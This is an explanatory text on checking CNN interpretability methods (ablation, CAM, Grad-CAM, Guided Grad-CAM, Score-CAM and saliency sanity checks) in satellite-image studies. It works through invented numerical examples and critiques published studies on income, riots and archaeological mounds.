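In this invented example, a network sorts 8,000 test images into three brightness classes. Replacing the output of its road filter with that filter's average output lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The researcher then does the same, one at a time, to 50 randomly chosen filters of similar strength from the same layer. Accuracy falls by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and it falls by at least 0.3 points for 12 of the 50 filters.

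Removing the road filter does only 0.1 points more damage than removing the average random filter, a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation. If we count the road filter among the candidates, the chance of a random filter doing at least as much damage is about (12 + 1)/(50 + 1), or 25%. This gives no good reason to think that the network depends on the road filter more than on an ordinary one. If the standard deviation had been only 0.02 points, the difference would have been five standard deviations, though still small in absolute terms.

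Even the fall of 0.3 points, a net loss of 24 correct answers, is uncertain. Suppose 112 answers change from right to wrong and 88 from wrong to right. If the filter made no difference to accuracy, the net change would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √200, or 14 answers. The observed loss is only 1.7 times that.

The researcher cannot conclude that roads don't matter, because other filters may also detect them, and the effect may be confined to a few images. Suppose the researcher had decided in advance to examine the 500 images with major roads separately. If removing the road filter lowers accuracy on those images by 4 points, while removing a random filter lowers it by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the network does depend on the road filter in those images. The 4-point drop would account for 20 of the 24 lost answers.

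If the road filter has no unusual effect there either, the next step is to remove all five filters that follow roads. A fall of 6 points, against an average of 1.1 for random groups of five (standard deviation 0.4), would suggest that the network relies on the five together and that they can compensate for one another. To find out whether the network uses the roads themselves, the researcher would still need to paint them out and leave the houses and verges.

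## Heat maps tied to a prediction

Ablation measures how much a prediction depends on one filter, so a researcher has to repeat it for every filter of interest. A class heat map is quicker because it combines all the filters of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, into a single picture of where the evidence for one class lies.

### How CAM and Grad-CAM combine filters

Class activation mapping, or CAM, was designed for networks with a simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each activation map into one number. A linear classifier then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the products to get a score for each class. If *A*<sup>(*k*)</sup> is the activation map of filter *k*, *Z* is its number of cells and *w* is the filter's weight for class *c*, the score is, apart from a constant,

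$$Y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^{(k)}_{i,j}\Big)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M^c_{i,j},\qquad M^c_{i,j}=\sum_k w^c_k A^{(k)}_{i,j}$$

The order of the two sums does not affect the result, so the score is also the average of the grid *M*. This grid is the CAM heat map, and each cell is its location's contribution to the score. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, but this adds no real detail, just as with a single filter's map.

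In this invented example, a network with three filters and maps of two by two cells computes a score for "high income".

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree filter | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | +2 |
| Roof filter | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Water filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| CAM heat map | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | |

The score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 1, which is also the average of the heat map.

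Many networks have a more complicated ending, with several layers after the last activation maps, so no single weight links a filter to a class. Grad-CAM replaces the weight with a gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as a cell's response increases. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give the formula, which averages the gradient over all the cells of a map and applies a ReLU to the weighted sum:

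$$\omega^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^{(k)}_{i,j}},\qquad G^c_{i,j}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \omega^c_k A^{(k)}_{i,j}\Big)$$

In the example, raising any cell of the tree filter's map by 1 raises the map's average by 0.25 and the score by 0.5. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 0.5, −0.25 and 0, a quarter of the CAM weights. After the ReLU sets negative values to 0, the heat map is 2 in the top left cell and 0 in the other three. For a network that ends this way, Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM with the negative values set to 0.

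Grad-CAM maps are as coarse as the layer they come from. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens them by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation, which Oughton and Mathur used, sets negative gradients to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. A pixel with a guided gradient of 0.5 gets a value of 1 where the Grad-CAM map is 2, and 0 where the map is 0.

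Score-CAM weights each filter's map by a class score instead of using gradients. To get that score, it dims the input image wherever the filter's response is weak and runs the dimmed image through the network.

### What the weights add and what the sum hides

The weights show how much each filter contributes to a prediction, which a single filter's activation map does not. In the example, the water filter has the strongest response, but its weight for "high income" is zero, so it does not appear in the heat map. A figure with only the water filter's activation map might have convinced readers that the network uses water to predict income.

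However, the sum doesn't show which filters contributed. The 8 in the top left cell could also have come from eight filters that each contributed 1, so a bright patch over a road doesn't show that the network has a road filter. Opposing contributions also cancel out. In the top right cell, the trees contribute +4 and the roofs −4, so the heat map shows 0, as it would for empty ground. In the bottom row, roofs lower the score, but the ReLU sets those cells to 0, which makes them look irrelevant.

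To see one filter's effect, a researcher can plot its term in the sum, which is its activation map multiplied by its weight. In a network with the simple ending, this term gives the filter's exact contribution to the score. The tree filter contributes 3, the roof filter −2 and the water filter 0, and setting a filter's map to zero removes that contribution. With more layers after the maps, the gradient gives only a local estimate of the filter's effect, and ablating the filter can change the score by a different amount.

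In networks with more layers at the end, averaging the gradient over the whole map also hides differences between locations. Klotz and colleagues consider two objects that activate the same filter in different places. Suppose the response is 6 at both, and the gradient is 0.9 at the first and 0.1 at the second. Grad-CAM weights both equally, so they look equally important. If the gradients were 0.5 and −0.5, the average would be zero and both objects would vanish from that filter's contribution. Satellite images are especially prone to this because one scene often contains many objects and several kinds of land cover. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five airplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one.

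### Income in five French cities

In *Interpretable socioeconomic status inference from aerial imagery through urban patterns*, Levy Abitbol and Karsai (2020) trained networks to predict income classes from aerial images of five French cities. The pixels were 20 centimetres wide, small enough to show single cars and garden sheds. The study went further than printing a few heat maps.

To find out which parts of a city the predictions came from, they computed Guided Grad-CAM maps and laid them over the Urban Atlas, a European map that divides cities into polygons by land use. They added up the Guided Grad-CAM values inside the polygons of each land-use class and compared that class's share of the total with its share of the area. For land-use class *u*, with *g* for the value at a pixel, the activation ratio is

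$$R_u=\frac{\sum_{p\in u} g_p\,\big/\,\sum_{p} g_p}{\text{area of }u\,/\,\text{total area}}$$

If housing covers 40% of the area and holds 60% of the activation, the ratio of its activation share to its area share is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The remaining 60% of the area holds 40% of the activation, a ratio of 0.67. Housing pixels therefore have, on average, 2.25 times as much activation as other pixels. This method is clearly better than choosing examples by eye because it uses every pixel and adjusts for the size of each class.

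The networks gave more weight to residential areas. Levy Abitbol and Karsai concluded that the trained models "disregard the spatial correlations existing between urban class and socioeconomic status". For example, if richer households tend to live near parks, a network could use parks to predict income, but the heat maps showed no evidence of this. A focus on housing makes sense because every place with a recorded income has homes in it, and the size of houses and gardens may reveal more about income than the nearest park does.

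The ratio is weaker evidence that a network ignores something. A network might recognise a park from a few pixels along its edge and rely on it heavily, while the rest of the park stays dark and keeps the ratio low. A ratio above 1 also doesn't show what the network uses within residential areas. Levy Abitbol and Karsai claim only that their work paves the way for more interpretable models. Covering the parks in the images and measuring the change in predicted income would be a more direct test.

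Höhl and colleagues misreport this finding in their review of explainable AI in remote sensing. They write that the study used Grad-CAM to identify that commercial and residential units are characterised by low income and natural areas by higher income. Those links come from comparing the land-use map with the income data, which requires no neural network. The heat maps instead suggested that the models disregard such links. The review's text also calls the method Grad-CAM, although its table correctly lists Guided Grad-CAM. The two methods perform very differently in tests.

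### Heat maps from randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. The reasoning is similar to that of the untrained-network control for single filters. If a method produces much the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't explain what the network learned.

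In their first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. After each step, they compared the new maps with the originals. They used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

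In their second test, they kept the training procedure but shuffled the labels. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a heat map explains how a network recognises a digit, it should look quite different for a network that never learned to recognise digits.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass these tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The guided maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible-looking parts of the image. However, by one measure of image similarity, SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

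The failing maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple formula that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which may explain the resemblance. A reconstructed image of a bird shows the bird's outline even if the network cannot recognise birds. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors".

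*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the tests prove, arguing that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a good explanation and an edge detector will both mark that object, so similar maps are unsurprising. The paper therefore uses images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to recognise each. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did. It marked the object that determined the label, and its maps were visibly different from those of a random network.

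*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the original tests to networks that locate objects and found that one of them, EfficientDet-D0, gave good explanations that passed. Results depend on the network as well as the method, so the 2018 results don't show how Guided Grad-CAM behaves on every network. Guided maps may do better on aerial images of cities because these contain many objects, like the images in the 2021 study. But guided backpropagation passed that study in a task where one object clearly determined the label, and no single object does that for income.

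### Could edges alone produce the French result?

The failed tests raise a specific doubt about the French study, because built-up areas are full of edges. The following calculation is an inference that neither Levy Abitbol and Karsai nor Adebayo and colleagues tested.

Suppose Guided Grad-CAM marked nothing but edges. If housing covers a share *a* of the area and has *q* times as many edge pixels per square metre as the rest, its activation ratio would be

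$$R=\frac{q}{aq+1-a}$$

With *a* = 0.4 and *q* = 2.25, this gives 2.25/(0.9 + 0.6) = 1.5, the same as in the earlier example. Edges might make up 18% of the pixels in residential areas and 8% elsewhere. At 20 centimetres per pixel, roofs, fences, paths and parked cars could easily produce that many more edges than lawns and open water.

Edges would also explain why the heat maps did not follow the links between land use and income, because an edge detector has no information about income. The two main findings are therefore what one would expect from a method that responded only to edges, even if the network's predictions were excellent.

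There are good reasons to doubt that edges are the whole explanation. Car parks, railway yards and tree canopies also have many edges at this resolution, so an edge detector should give them high ratios too. If housing scored well above them, something else would have to be involved. Guided Grad-CAM also multiplies in the Grad-CAM map, which does respond to training. That map could shift activation from one polygon to another even where the fine detail looks unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues compared whole maps, not totals over polygons, so their result may not apply to the activation ratio.

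Researchers could settle the matter by computing the ratio three more times on the same images and polygons, once with an ordinary edge detector, once with Guided Grad-CAM on a network with random weights, and once with Grad-CAM alone on the trained network. If housing has a ratio of 1.5 in the trained network and 1.45 with the edge detector, the French result shows little more than where the edges are. If the edge detector and the random network both give about 1, edges can't explain it. Each comparison should use the same images because the ratio depends on how much of the area is housing. If housing covered 80% of the area and *q* were still 2.25, the ratio would fall to 1.13.

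### How researchers check their heat maps

Most remote-sensing studies don't test their heat maps. Höhl and colleagues found 72 publications that used methods that trace a prediction backwards through the network, mainly variants of CAM. They report that most of the literature they reviewed relies on anecdotal evidence, often "arbitrarily selected or cherry-picked examples". Only 15 studies evaluated their explanations numerically. (Klotz and colleagues, citing the same review, put the number at 16 out of roughly 200.) Only one study, on crop modelling with five participants, asked experts to judge the explanations.

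In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to tell real satellite images from AI-generated ones, with 87% accuracy. Yerzhanuly prints one Grad-CAM map of a fake image, with bright areas along inconsistent lake edges and irregular vegetation, and says that such methods help to validate the model's trustworthiness. One map can't show how often the network relies on the same clues, or whether it relies on similar places in real images. Yerzhanuly also froze all the convolutional layers after training on ImageNet photographs and trained only the final classifier, so the heat map shows a new weighting of filters that had learned nothing from satellite images.

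The best-known comparison of methods on land-cover tasks is a 2021 study by Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos, which Höhl and colleagues summarise. It tested eight methods that work backwards through the network, including Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, and two that alter the image. Of those two, occlusion covers part of the image at a time, while LIME removes groups of similar neighbouring pixels and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. The study measured how much a map changes after a slight change to the image, how large its file is (a rough sign of how concentrated the map is), how long it takes to compute, and how fast accuracy falls as the pixels marked as most important are removed.

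No method was clearly best. Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME were the most stable under small changes to the image, but their maps were coarse. Stability and coarseness may well be related, since a map with large cells has little fine detail to lose. Stability is also a limited test of an explanation, because a map that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable. Höhl and colleagues mention another remote-sensing study that randomised both weights and labels. It found that Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, but that Grad-CAM had low faithfulness, meaning that its maps poorly reflected how the network actually worked.

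Klotz and colleagues examined ten measures for testing heat maps and five methods for producing them on three collections of satellite images, and found that the measures can fail on such images. In one image, the network gave "agricultural land" a score of 0.90. The score rose to 0.99 when the researchers covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, and it was still 0.38 when most of the image was black. A black patch may look unlike anything in the training data, and covering part of a large field leaves plenty of farmland in view. Both problems affect measures that test a heat map by removing pixels.

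Measures of location are also unreliable for large classes. If forest covers 80% of an image, a heat map placed at random will have about 80% of its activation on forest. Klotz and colleagues found that measures based on robustness and randomisation were more consistent, so the 2018 randomisation tests are a sensible first check for satellite networks.

A heat map can also match an expert's outline without explaining the network. In *Deep learning solutions for domain-specific image segmentation*, Vadineanu (2025) trained three kinds of network to recognise ancient settlement mounds in northern Mesopotamia on 1960s spy-satellite photographs. All three classified more than 99% of the validation images correctly. Vadineanu then turned the heat maps (called "activation maps" in the thesis) into outlines and compared them with an expert's outlines using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the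 shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Smoothed Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| ResNet34 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The mean IoUs are about 0.27 and 0.43. The guided method, which Vadineanu smoothed to join up its scattered pixels, gave much better outlines and varied less between networks. It succeeded in producing training outlines with little effort, which was one of Vadineanu's aims, but it is ambiguous evidence of what the networks respond to. A mound has a visible edge and a shadow, so a method that mainly follows edges would trace it well. The step that turned maps into outlines also compared neighbouring pixels of the photograph, which would pull the outlines towards visible boundaries. The consistency across three networks may therefore come partly from the photographs.

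### Masking the heat map in images of riots

In *From Prediction to Explanation*, Warnke and Runfola (2025) tested heat maps by removing what the maps highlighted. They trained a ResNet-18 on satellite images of urban areas in 24 countries, each covering a square kilometre with pixels three to four metres wide. Half of the images showed neighbourhoods a day or two before a riot or protest, and the rest showed other urban areas nearby. The network classified 89.4% of 6,490 test images correctly.

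Warnke and Runfola then computed a Score-CAM map for each image, set the pixels with values above 0.8 to zero, and ran the images through the network again. The masks covered only 1.6% of an image on average, but accuracy fell to 68.5%.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Riot images classified correctly | 89.5% | 49.5% |
| Other images classified correctly | 89.4% | 87.6% |

The large fall from such small masks suggests that Score-CAM found evidence the network relies on. But about half of the riot images kept their classification, and the effect varied widely by country. Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points in the United Kingdom and by 12 in Iran, where the network had been more accurate before masking. Warnke and Runfola concluded that Score-CAM did not consistently identify the regions that mattered.

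Warnke and Runfola tried a range of cut-offs and chose 0.8 because at that value the network missed about as many riots as it recognised. The 49.5% result was therefore bound to be close to 50%, and the small share of the image they had to cover to reach it is more informative.

They also reported no comparison with masks of the same size and shape in random places. Black patches might push any image towards "no riot", which would lower the score on riot images and leave the others almost unchanged, as the table shows. The farmland example from Klotz and colleagues shows that a black patch can shift a score in an unexpected direction. If random masks lowered accuracy by one or two points, most of the 21-point fall would be due to where Score-CAM placed the masks, but if they lowered it by 15, little of it would be.

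Warnke and Runfola also asked whether land use could explain what the network had found. They used a map with seven classes, including roads, open space and several types of housing. A linear regression on each image's land-use shares explained only 10% of the variation between riot and non-riot images. They then compared the land use inside the highlighted regions with that of the whole image by adding up the absolute differences between the seven shares. This sum averaged 0.70. They judged the two land-use mixes to be similar because they took the largest possible sum to be 7 and tested against half of that, 3.5.

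Shares that add up to one can't differ by that much. The largest possible total difference is 2, which occurs, for example, when a highlighted region is all road and the whole image has no road. Every region would therefore have counted as similar under this test. A difference of 0.70 means that 35% of a region's land use would have to change class to match the whole image.

That result may still be ordinary, because the highlighted area averages about 16,000 square metres, roughly 126 metres on a side, and any area that small will usually have a different mix of land use from the surrounding square kilometre. Random regions of the same size would show how much difference to expect. If they also averaged 0.70, the heat maps would not favour any land use. If they averaged 0.40, land use would distinguish the highlighted regions, and the next step would be to use the French study's activation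 ratio to find which classes were over-represented.
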